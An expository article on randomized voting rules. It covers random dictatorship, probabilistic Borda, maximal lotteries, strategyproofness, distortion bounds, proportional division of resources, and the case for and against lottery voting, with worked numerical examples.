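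Weak strategyproofness allows many more rules. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) prove that a rule giving each alternative its share of the total score is weakly strategyproof if the scores meet three conditions whenever two neighbours on a ballot are swapped. The alternative that moves up must not lose points, the scores of alternatives outside the swap must stay the same, and the score of the one that moves down may change only if the score of the one that moves up also changes. Plurality and Copeland scores meet these conditions, and so do their higher powers, which bring the lottery as close as one likes to the deterministic rule. Exponentials of Borda scores also meet them, so softmax over Borda scores is weakly strategyproof at every temperature.

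A rule can pass the weak test and still give voters a strong reason to lie. Take the three voters with the ranking abc and the two with bca again, and apply softmax to their Borda scores at a temperature of 0.1. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with probability 0.00005. If one of the first three submits acb instead, a's chance rises to 1/2, while c's chance rises by less than one in ten trillion. Almost anyone who preferred a would tell this lie, yet the rule passes the weak test because the lie also slightly raises the chance of c, the voter's last choice. Maximal lotteries fail even this test, since the lie at the start of this section helps the voter whatever their utilities are.

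Truthful voting is harder to guarantee when voters can rank alternatives as tied. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) shows that, with such ties allowed and at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule can be both efficient and weakly strategyproof. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery is better for some voter and at least as good for all the rest, judged by stochastic dominance. A computer found the proof, which uses 47 profiles, and a proof checker verified it.

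Random dictatorship meets all these conditions when no voter ranks two alternatives equally, so the problem is how to extend it to ballots with ties. *Random serial dictatorship* puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the list to their favourites among the remaining alternatives. In one of Brandl and colleagues' examples, a and b each win with probability 7/24, and c and d each win with probability 5/24. Two of the four voters would prefer a coin toss between a and b, and the other two would like it equally well.

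Voters might also prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome, as in the argument for maximal lotteries from Arrow's conditions. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) uses this comparison to define both efficiency and strategyproofness. With at least four alternatives and three, five, or at least seven voters, no anonymous and neutral rule satisfies both, even when voters' rankings have no ties.

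Random dictatorship is not efficient. Suppose three voters have the ranking abc, one has bac and one has cab. Random dictatorship then elects a with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each. The first three voters would prefer to elect a for certain. The other two are indifferent if they compare the chance of getting something better than a with the chance of getting something worse, because both chances are 1/5. By this comparison, electing a for certain helps three voters and hurts nobody.

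Lederer keeps expected utility but requires honesty to be the best choice only for voters with certain kinds of utilities. One of his rules elects an alternative for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Suppose there are ten voters, k is 1, and eight voters rank x first, while Ann ranks y first and Ben ranks z first. If Ann votes honestly, x wins with probability 80 percent, and y and z with 10 percent each. If she votes for x, it wins for certain. Voting for x would therefore give up a 10 percent chance of y to avoid a 10 percent chance of z, so she will be honest if she likes y enough. In general, voters can't gain by lying if the gap in utility between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last.

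This workaround fails if voters are almost indifferent between their top two alternatives. A rule that is strategyproof for such voters and never elects dominated alternatives can guarantee an alternative a winning probability hardly higher than its share of first choices. Lederer proves that, with four or more alternatives, no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and also be strategyproof for any set of utility functions that treats the alternatives symmetrically, even if the set contains only one function for each ranking.

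### The incentive to vote

Under the proportional positional rules, an honest voter never does better by staying at home. When a voter joins an electorate of n, the new lottery is a weighted average of the old lottery, with weight n/(n+1), and the lottery given by the new ballot alone, with weight 1/(n+1). The new ballot's lottery puts as much probability as the rule allows on that voter's best alternatives, so the average stochastically dominates the old lottery for that voter.

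If a sixth voter with the ranking abc joins the five-voter profile, the probabilistic Borda lottery changes from (0.333, 0.400, 0.267) to (0.389, 0.389, 0.222). Under random dictatorship, the new voter raises a's probability from 0.4 to 0.5. Brandt notes that a new voter always strictly gains under random dictatorship, unless their favourite was already certain to win. Under probabilistic Borda, a new voter doesn't change the lottery if everyone else already has the same ranking as them.

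Maximal lotteries don't reward abstaining either, if voters prefer whichever lottery is likelier to give the better outcome. But one voter often can't change the Condorcet winner, so many voters gain nothing by voting. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that, with four or more alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule can be efficient when lotteries are compared this way and also give every voter a strict gain from voting whenever a gain is possible.

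### Whether honest ballots measure quality better

Honest ballots remove one source of error. Under deterministic Borda, voters may rank a strong rival to their favorite last to hurt its chances. Its low score then reflects their tactics as well as their opinions, and nobody can separate the two from the scores alone. A strategyproof rule gives voters no reason to do this, so their rankings are more likely to reflect their real preferences.

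However, this protection depends on drawing the winner from the lottery, and Zhao and colleagues meant the probabilities as advice. If a hiring committee computes probabilistic Borda and then hires the candidate with the highest probability, it is using deterministic Borda, and the voter who submits acb instead of abc gains again. The employees who answer the system's questions don't submit ballots, so the theorems about voters don't cover them.

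Random dictatorship, probabilistic Borda and randomised Copeland are all strategyproof, so even if every voter is honest, the group still has to choose whether the winning probabilities should reflect support, average rank or majority victories.

Asking voters how strongly they prefer each alternative doesn't solve the problem. According to Brandt, Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that even when ballots state utilities, a strategyproof rule for three or more alternatives must be a random dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences between alternatives. Such a rule would use the utilities only to find each voter's favourite. A group that wants to measure benefit therefore has to accept some incentive to exaggerate, or get its information from a source other than the ballots that decide the outcome.

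The lottery with the highest expected welfare may still summarise the ballots poorly. Armstrong and Mattei compare the randomised positional rules, which are strategyproof, by expected welfare. Every list of points is a mixture of components that each reward a voter's top k alternatives equally, so one of these components always does at least as well as any mixture. If the voters' utilities are independent and no alternative has an advantage beforehand, the best component is k = 1, or random dictatorship, which ignores everything below first place on the ballots. It gives one voter their favourite, and for everyone else the result is no better or worse than a random pick.

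A group can make its probabilities more accurate if results later show which alternatives were good. Haghtalab and colleagues propose giving more weight to voters whose past rankings turned out well, such as engineers who favoured prototypes that later sold. They aim to bring the group's average loss over many decisions close to that of its best single member. Under a randomised positional rule, the group's expected loss is the weighted average of the losses each voter's ranking would have produced alone, and suitable weights can achieve this aim without further randomness. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no such weights exist for rules that satisfy a probabilistic version of Condorcet's principle. Majority rule illustrates the difficulty, because a tiny change in weights near one half can replace a good decision with a bad one.

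## Drawing a winner, dividing a resource or electing the top scorer

A group that has a lottery must still decide how to use it. Suppose that two of three friends want to eat at restaurant a and the third prefers b. Random dictatorship and probabilistic Borda both assign probability 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. Going to a pleases two friends and going to b pleases one, so drawing from this lottery satisfies 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the group on average. Going to a without a draw satisfies 2/3.

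A proportional draw between two alternatives never satisfies more voters on average than the majority's choice. If a share q ≥ 1/2 of the voters prefers a, the draw satisfies an average share of q² + (1−q)², which is (1−q)(2q−1) less than the share q satisfied by choosing a. The shortfall is zero when the vote is tied or unanimous and largest, at one eighth of the voters, when q is 3/4.

### Why a definite choice does better on average

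Counting satisfied voters ignores how much each of them cares. The third friend, for example, might be allergic to everything on a's menu. Without such information, though, the group can still expect to do better by choosing the majority's favourite. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, prove that majority rule maximises expected total welfare for two alternatives when all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Under this assumption, a voter who prefers a gains as much from a's victory, on average, as a voter who prefers b gains from b's.

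However many alternatives there are, each has an expected welfare given the ballots and the distribution of utilities. The expected welfare of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the winning probabilities, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Electing the alternative with the highest expected welfare therefore does at least as well as any draw.

To find that alternative, a group needs to know the average utility of the alternative a voter ranks in each place. The group gives each place points equal to that average and elects the alternative with the most points, a method Gonczarowski and colleagues credit to Boutilier and co-authors (2015). If the utilities for three alternatives are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a voter's first choice has an average utility of 3/4, the second 1/2 and the last 1/4. In the five-voter profile, the expected utility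 per voter is then 0.50 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.45 for c.

| What the group does | Expected utility per voter |
|---|---|
| Elects b, the Borda winner | 0.550 |
| Draws by random dictatorship | 0.510 |
| Draws by probabilistic Borda | 0.507 |
| Draws by Borda with 3, 2 and 1 points | 0.503 |
| Draws by randomised Copeland or from the maximal lottery | 0.500 |
| Ignores the ballots and picks at random | 0.500 |

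In the row with 3, 2 and 1 points, the points are proportional to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the expected utilities of a voter's first, second and third choices if utilities are uniform. Under that assumption, the winning probabilities, 10/30, 11/30 and 9/30, are exactly proportional to the alternatives' expected utilities, so they measure expected benefit correctly. But the lottery is a poor way to choose a winner. The three alternatives are almost equally good, so their probabilities are almost equal, and the draw passes over the best one nearly two times in three.

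There are two replies to the argument for a definite choice. The first is that a group may care about the voters' chances as well as the result. A coin toss between Ann's favourite and Ben's still leaves one of them with nothing, but beforehand each has an even chance. A group that values this equality has a reason to toss the coin, even though the toss doesn't raise average welfare.

The other approach is to average a ratio. Gonczarowski and colleagues average the welfare a rule delivers divided by the best welfare possible, and on this measure deterministic rules are again as good as randomised ones. If they had instead divided the best welfare by the welfare delivered, randomised rules could look far better. Suppose that one of two alternatives is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which. Electing either one gives a ratio of 1 with probability 1/2 and an infinite ratio otherwise,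 so the average is infinite. A coin toss delivers an expected welfare of 1/2, for a ratio of 2.

Groups rarely know the distribution of their members' utilities, so Gonczarowski and colleagues propose *binomial voting*, a deterministic positional rule whose points don't depend on that distribution. With four alternatives, a voter's first to fourth choices receive 15, 11, 5 and 1 points. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 with median ν, the rule achieves at least ν/2 of the expected welfare of the best rule for that distribution. With a median of 0.5, the guarantee is only a quarter.

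### The best lottery to draw from

A group may want to draw a winner anyway, perhaps because voters then have no reason to lie. In that case, random dictatorship is the best of the proportional positional rules if voters are independent and no alternative has an advantage beforehand. Armstrong and Mattei prove this for the *power mean* of utilities, which includes the ordinary average. The power mean raises each voter's utility to a power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, as p approaches 0, the utility of the worst-off voter as p goes to minus infinity, and that of the best-off voter as p goes to infinity.

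For deterministic rules, the best points depend heavily on p. In large electorates, they approach plurality's when only the best-off voter counts and veto's (one point for every place but the last) when only the worst-off voter counts. With uniform utilities and p = 1, they are Borda's. Among proportional positional rules, however, random dictatorship is best for every p. Since its lottery is the best one to draw from under such different ideas of a good outcome, the reason can't be that it measures any one of them.

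Random dictatorship also gains very little over picking an alternative at random. Suppose that 100 voters have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, for 20 alternatives. A random pick gives the average voter a utility of 0.5. Random dictatorship raises this only to about 0.505, because it helps just one voter in 100. Electing the Borda winner raises it to about 0.553, and someone who could see all the utilities could raise it only to 0.554.

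Random dictatorship may no longer be the best rule when voters' utilities are related. Suppose that half of the voters rank three alternatives left, middle, right and the other half rank them right, middle, left, and that every voter has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. Random dictatorship never elects the middle and gives an average utility of 0.5. If each voter instead gives one point to each of their top two alternatives, the middle wins with probability 1/2 and the average rises to 0.7. Electing the middle with certainty gives 0.9. If the voters are interchangeable, the best proportional positional rule still gives equal points to each voter's top k alternatives, but k can be greater than 1.

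Armstrong and Mattei simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 alternatives, scoring each rule on a scale where 0 means it did no better than picking a winner at random and 1 means it elected the best alternative every time. Random dictatorship usually scored highest among the randomised rules, even where some alternatives had an advantage. The exception was a model that places voters and alternatives at random in a cube and makes utility fall with distance, where a larger k did better. On every distribution they tried, the randomised rules scored much lower than the deterministic ones.

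### Guarding against the worst case

A rule that does well on average can still do badly for a particular electorate. Suppose that 50 voters prefer a, 50 prefer b, and each voter's two utilities add up to 1. If a rule elects a, its supporters may be almost indifferent, with utilities near 0.5 for both, while b's supporters care only about b. Total welfare is then about 25 for a and 75 for b, so electing a yields a third of the maximum. Electing b carries the same risk, since a's supporters may be the ones with the strong preference. A coin toss yields an expected welfare of 50 in either case, which is two-thirds of the maximum.

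The *distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total welfare to the rule's expected welfare, over all ballots and all utilities consistent with them. In this tied vote, the worst ratio is 3 for choosing either alternative outright and 1.5 for a coin flip. Randomness helps because the utilities must be fixed before the coin lands, and no choice of utilities makes both outcomes bad.

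Deterministic Borda's ratio can be much worse than 3. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives abcd, cbad and dbac. Alternative b wins with 6 points, ahead of a with 5, c with 4 and d with 3. If each voter cares only about their first choice, b has no value to any of them, and the ratio is infinite. Probabilistic Borda elects one of the voters' favourites with probability 2/3, so its ratio on the same ballots is 1.5.

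Researchers usually compare rules by assuming that each voter's utilities add up to 1 and are otherwise unrestricted. Ebadian and colleagues worked out how the distortion of the common proportional rules grows with the number of alternatives, m. The table ignores constant factors.

| Rule | Growth of distortion |
|---|---|
| Deterministic Borda | No limit |
| Best deterministic rule | m² |
| Random dictatorship | m√m |
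| Probabilistic Borda | m^(5/4) |
| Equal chances, ignoring the ballots | m |
| Proportional rule for harmonic points | √m times a logarithmic factor |
| Best randomised rule | √m |

Surprisingly, random dictatorship and probabilistic Borda rank below a rule that ignores the ballots. Suppose, for example, that 100 voters choose among 101 alternatives. Each voter has a different first choice, and all of them rank x second. Each voter gets a utility of 0.5 from either of their top two alternatives and nothing from the rest, so total utility is 50 for x and 0.5 for every other alternative. Random dictatorship never elects x, so its total utility is 0.5. A uniform draw elects x with probability 1/101, which gives an expected total of about 1. Drawing the winner in proportion to harmonic points (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) elects x with probability of about 0.096, which gives an expected total of about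 5.3.

In this example, any sensible deterministic rule that uses more than voters' first choices would elect x. Different rules perform worst in different elections, and distortion measures only each rule's worst case. It is a pessimistic guarantee for someone who knows nothing about the voters.

Ebadian and colleagues also tested the rules on simulated ballots. Each simulated election had 100 voters and between 5 and 50 alternatives, and each voter's ranking was a noisy copy of a common one. For each rule, they looked for the utilities consistent with those rankings that made it perform worst. Random dictatorship beat deterministic plurality, Borda, harmonic and 3-approval (one point for each of a voter's top three) at almost every level of noise and number of alternatives.

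Armstrong and Mattei reached the opposite conclusion with the same number of voters. The results are compatible because one simulation assigns utilities at random and the other assigns the most damaging utilities the ballots allow. A group should elect the top scorer if it has good reason to think its members are fairly typical. If it fears that a silent minority has a great deal at stake, it has a reason to draw a winner at random instead, though even then the proportional rules in common use are far from the best.

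The best randomised rules are hard to explain to voters, so Ebadian and colleagues also considered rules that draw the winner from a shortlist with equal chances. No such rule can keep distortion below the order of m^(2/3), and they found one that achieves the order of m^(4/5). In their simulations, the best length for a shortlist of top scorers was at most five, unless the rankings were close to pure noise.

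### When preferences depend on distance

Distortion is much smaller when preferences have some structure. In *metric distortion*, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and voters rank nearer alternatives higher. The rule uses only these rankings. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio between the expected total distance from voters to the winner and the smallest total distance for any alternative.

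Suppose that a and b are one mile apart. Of 100 voters, 50 live at b and 50 live at the midpoint and narrowly prefer a. The voters' total distance is 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 1 = 75 miles to a and 25 miles to b, so a rule that breaks the tie for a has a ratio of 3. A coin toss gives an average total distance of 50 miles, for a ratio of 2.

With any number of alternatives, 3 is the best that a deterministic rule can guarantee. Random dictatorship also guarantees 3. To prove this, let o be the best alternative, and suppose that the official draws Ann, whose favourite is f. Any voter Ben's distance to f is at most his distance to o, plus the distance from o to Ann, plus the distance from Ann to f. Ann likes f at least as much as o, so she is at least as close to f as to o. Ben's distance to f is therefore at most his distance to o plus twice Ann's distance to o. Averaging this bound over all voters in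 both roles gives three times the average distance to o.

*The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) collects the known limits. Maximal lotteries guarantee a metric distortion of at most 3 if they use the majority margins and 4 if they use only who beats whom. The best rule known guarantees 2.753, and no rule can guarantee less than 2.112. In the paper's simulated elections, average distortions were well below these guarantees and similar across rules. Frank and Lederer also prove that if every ranking is equally likely and there are many voters, every reasonable randomised rule ends up with a distortion between 2 and 2 + 1/(m−1), where m is the number of alternatives. On this measure, choosing between established rules matters less than the worst cases suggest.

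In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) prove that a voting rule can achieve a distortion below 3 without finely graded probabilities, by drawing the winner from a published list with each entry equally likely. A candidate may appear on the list more than once, but the list never exceeds a fixed length, however many voters and candidates there are. Cai and colleagues compare this to ancient Rome, which elected two consuls a year who took turns leading each month. The proof doesn't give a practical list length, and the improvement on 3 may be tiny.

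Maximal lotteries also limit how bad any single outcome can be, not only the average. If a maximal lottery gives an alternative a positive probability, that alternative's total distance from the voters is at most about 8.12 times that of the best one. Random dictatorship has no such limit, because a single voter far from everybody else can give a distant alternative a chance of winning.

### When rankings are noisy

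The infinite ratio for Borda relied on voters who all ranked b second, even though it was worth nothing to them. It is strange that they would all rank b above the other worthless alternatives. Alipour and Goyal remove such coincidences by assuming that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a consistency parameter β. A voter who is indifferent between two alternatives is then equally likely to rank either above the other, and the pairwise votes of a large electorate partly reflect how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another.

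Under this model, deterministic Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most

β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5.07 for β = 5 and doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. Maximal lotteries do twice as well, with a bound half as large. Random dictatorship's distortion grows in proportion to m.

The reason is clear when one alternative is worth 1 to everybody and all the others are worth 0. With β = 5, the good alternative has a strength of e⁵, about 148, and each of the others has a strength of 1. Among 1,001 alternatives, a voter ranks the good one first with probability 148/1,148, or about 0.13, because the small chances of ranking each of the other 1,000 first add up. Random dictatorship therefore achieves about 13 percent of the best possible welfare. In a comparison with any one other alternative, however, a voter prefers the good one with probability 0.993,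 so deterministic Borda and Copeland almost certainly elect it when there are many voters.

This reverses part of the ranking in the earlier table. Deterministic Borda has no guarantee when rankings follow utilities exactly but a good guarantee when they are noisy, while random dictatorship has a weak guarantee in both cases. Some randomness still helps. Alipour and Goyal prove that deterministic rules based on majority margins rounded to a fixed precision can't get below about 5/8 of β, compared with about half of β for maximal lotteries.

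### Dividing instead of drawing

If the resource can be divided, the group can use the probabilities as shares. Suppose a radio station asks 1,000 listeners to rank five genres of music, and 501 rank them abcde while 499 rank them ebcda. The two camps disagree only about a and e, and everyone ranks b second.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 50.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.9% |
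| Probabilistic Borda | 20.04% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 19.96% |
| Randomised Copeland | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic Borda | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Probabilistic Borda gives c and d a combined 30 percent of the airtime, although all 1,000 listeners would prefer that time to go to b. The same numbers are accurate as a report of the listeners' rankings, because a, c and e all have an average rank close to third place. The 20 percent share for c reflects where listeners ranked it, but doesn't justify playing it.

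Maximal lotteries have the opposite fault. Alternative a beats every other genre by 501 votes to 499 or better, so it gets all the airtime, and 499 listeners hear only the music they like least. If two listeners in the first camp switched sides, e would get all the airtime instead. Airiau, Aziz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Portioning using ordinal preferences* why rules designed for drawing a winner often divide things badly. When a group must end up with one winner, it seems desirable to use chance as little as possible, so a rule that concentrates the probability looks good, but this reason doesn't apply to dividing a resource.

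Random dictatorship is the obvious fair division, since it lets each listener choose the music for a thousandth of the day. Whether it beats playing b all day depends on how much listeners value each genre, which the rankings don't show. Under random dictatorship, a listener in the first camp hears their favourite genre for 50.1 percent of the day and their least favourite for the rest. If the least favourite is worth nothing to them, they prefer b all day whenever b is worth more than 50.1 percent as much as a.

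### Sum, minimum and product

Airiau and colleagues design their own rules in two steps. They first turn each voter's ranking into points, such as Borda points, and treat these as if they were utilities. A voter's utility from a division is the average of the points, weighted by the shares. They then look for the division that is best for the group according to one of three standards:

- The *utilitarian* standard maximises the sum of the voters' utilities. Apart from ties, it gives everything to the alternative with the most points.
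- The *egalitarian* standard maximises the utility of the worst-off voter. A refinement called *leximin* then does the same for the second-worst-off voter, and so on.
- The *Nash* standard maximises the product of the utilities.

The example of the three friends shows how these standards differ when a first choice earns one point and nothing else does. If a gets a share r, the three utilities are r, r and 1 − r. Their sum, 1 + r, is largest when a gets everything. The smallest utility is largest when r is 1/2. The product, r²(1 − r), is largest when r is 2/3. In general, the Nash standard with plurality points gives each alternative its share of the first choices, so it is the same rule as random dictatorship.

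The product has this effect because it responds to proportional gains. Doubling one voter's utility from 1 to 2 raises it as much as doubling another's from 10 to 20. A utility of zero makes the whole product zero, so no voter is left with nothing if that can be avoided. A large group with the same ranking contributes many equal factors, so it has more influence than a small one.

In the radio example, all three standards give b the whole day if they use Borda points. Each listener then has a utility of 3, while dividing the day evenly between a and e would give each of them 2. The standards lead to different divisions in an example from Airiau and colleagues, where five employees decide how their company should divide its donations among five charities. Three employees rank the charities abcde, Ingrid ranks them ebcda, and John ranks them caedb.

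| Method | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Probabilistic Borda | 30% | 24% | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Largest sum of Borda utilities | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest minimum | 0 | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Largest product | 46% | 29% | 26% | 0 | 0 |

The division with the largest sum of utilities gives all the money to the charity that Ingrid ranks last. The egalitarian division gives each of the five employees a utility of 2.4, but it gives nothing to charity a, the first choice of three of them, and it would stay the same if thirty more employees shared those three employees' ranking. The Nash division gives charity a almost half the money, and this share would grow with the size of that group. Airiau and colleagues think either behaviour can be appropriate, depending on whether the aim is to be fair to individuals or to groups.

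They also define fairness to groups. Roughly, a group with a given percentage of the voters should be able to control the same percentage of the budget. A division fails this test, called the *SD-core*, if some group could make all its members better off by spending only its own percentage and leaving the rest unspent, whatever utilities lie behind their rankings. In the radio example, the maximal lottery fails because the 499 listeners would be better off using their 49.9 percent of the day to play e than hearing a all day. Probabilistic Borda fails because all the listeners together could move the time for c and d to b. The Nash rules always pass.

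A Nash share is the solution to an optimisation problem, not a score. In an earlier version of the work, Airiau, Aziz and colleagues consider four voters with the rankings abc, acb, cab and cab. Alternatives a and c have two first choices each, and their Borda scores are 6 and 5. The Nash division with Borda points gives a about 84 percent and c about 16 percent, but this doesn't mean that a is five times as good as c. One voter ranks c last, so a needs a large share to keep the product of the voters' utilities high.

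A simpler method works when voters only approve or disapprove of each alternative. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies the *conditional utilitarian* rule, a variant of random dictatorship. Each voter controls an equal share of the budget, which goes to whichever of the alternatives they approve has the most approvals overall. If the radio listeners each approve their top two genres, every share goes to b, but if they approve only their favourites, the result is the same as under random dictatorship. The rule is strategyproof in this setting and gives any group of like-minded voters influence proportional to its size.

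All these methods assume that a voter who prefers a to b always wants more of a and less of b. Airiau and colleagues consider this plausible for charities and for seats in parliament, but less so for a conference programme, where most people want some variety. Likewise, a listener whose favourite genre is jazz may not want jazz all day, but cannot express this in a ranking.

### Arguments for and against lottery voting

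The strongest reason to draw a political winner at random is that it lets permanent minorities win some of the time. If 499 of 1,000 citizens disagree with the rest on every question, a proportional draw gives them what they want 49.9 percent of the time, while majority rule never does.

Lottery voting for a legislature would also weaken the effect of district boundaries. If turnout is the same in all districts, a party's expected number of seats depends only on its total share of the vote, no matter how the district lines divide its supporters. The actual number would vary, but in Amar's proposal, a party with 40 percent of the vote in each of a hundred districts would win between 30 and 50 seats about 97 percent of the time and an outright majority less than 2 percent of the time.

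The averaging disappears when there are few seats. With 40 percent support in each of ten districts, the same party would win a majority of the seats with probability 0.17. For a single office, such as a president or a mayor, it would win with probability 0.40, against the wishes of the other 60 percent. A candidate whom 95 percent of the voters rank last, and the rest rank first, would win with probability 0.05. Over twenty elections, such a candidate would win at least once with probability 0.64. A rule could exclude candidates below a minimum number of votes, but their supporters would then have a reason to vote tactically.

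Lottery voting also weakens accountability. Elections are supposed to let voters remove officials who govern badly and keep those who govern well. Under lottery voting, a mayor with 90 percent support loses one election in ten, and one whose support has collapsed to 20 percent stays in office one time in five. Officials still have an incentive to be popular, but the result of any one election is weak evidence of what the voters thought. Gibbard, whose theorem singles out random dictatorship, said that this rule "leaves too much to chance".

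These objections are much weaker for small decisions that a group makes often, because good and bad luck then even out. Ebadian and colleagues recommend randomised rules for such decisions. They describe chance as generally unpalatable in rare, high-stakes democratic decisions, and note that it is common only in special cases, such as choosing juries and citizens' assemblies. There the lottery picks the people who will deliberate and doesn't overrule anyone's votes.

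There is little evidence so far on how the public would react to lottery voting. Aziz remarks that many people dislike such coin tosses, and Cai and colleagues say that voters can feel uneasy when broadly unacceptable candidates have a chance of winning, but neither paper offers survey data for these remarks. Ebadian and colleagues cite a study of a system for distributing food donations, in which the people affected liked that the method was a vote and that they could understand it. That system used deterministic Borda, so the finding is evidence for simple rules but not for random ones. Ebadian and colleagues leave it to future user studies to find out whether people find simple randomised rules satisfactory.

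Some real elections have used chance in a less visible way. Under the single transferable vote, a candidate with more votes than needed to win passes the surplus to other candidates, and officials may choose at random which ballots to transfer. Ireland has done this since 1922. Australia did it from 1918 to 1984, then switched to transferring a fraction of every ballot after critics objected that a recount could not reproduce the draw.
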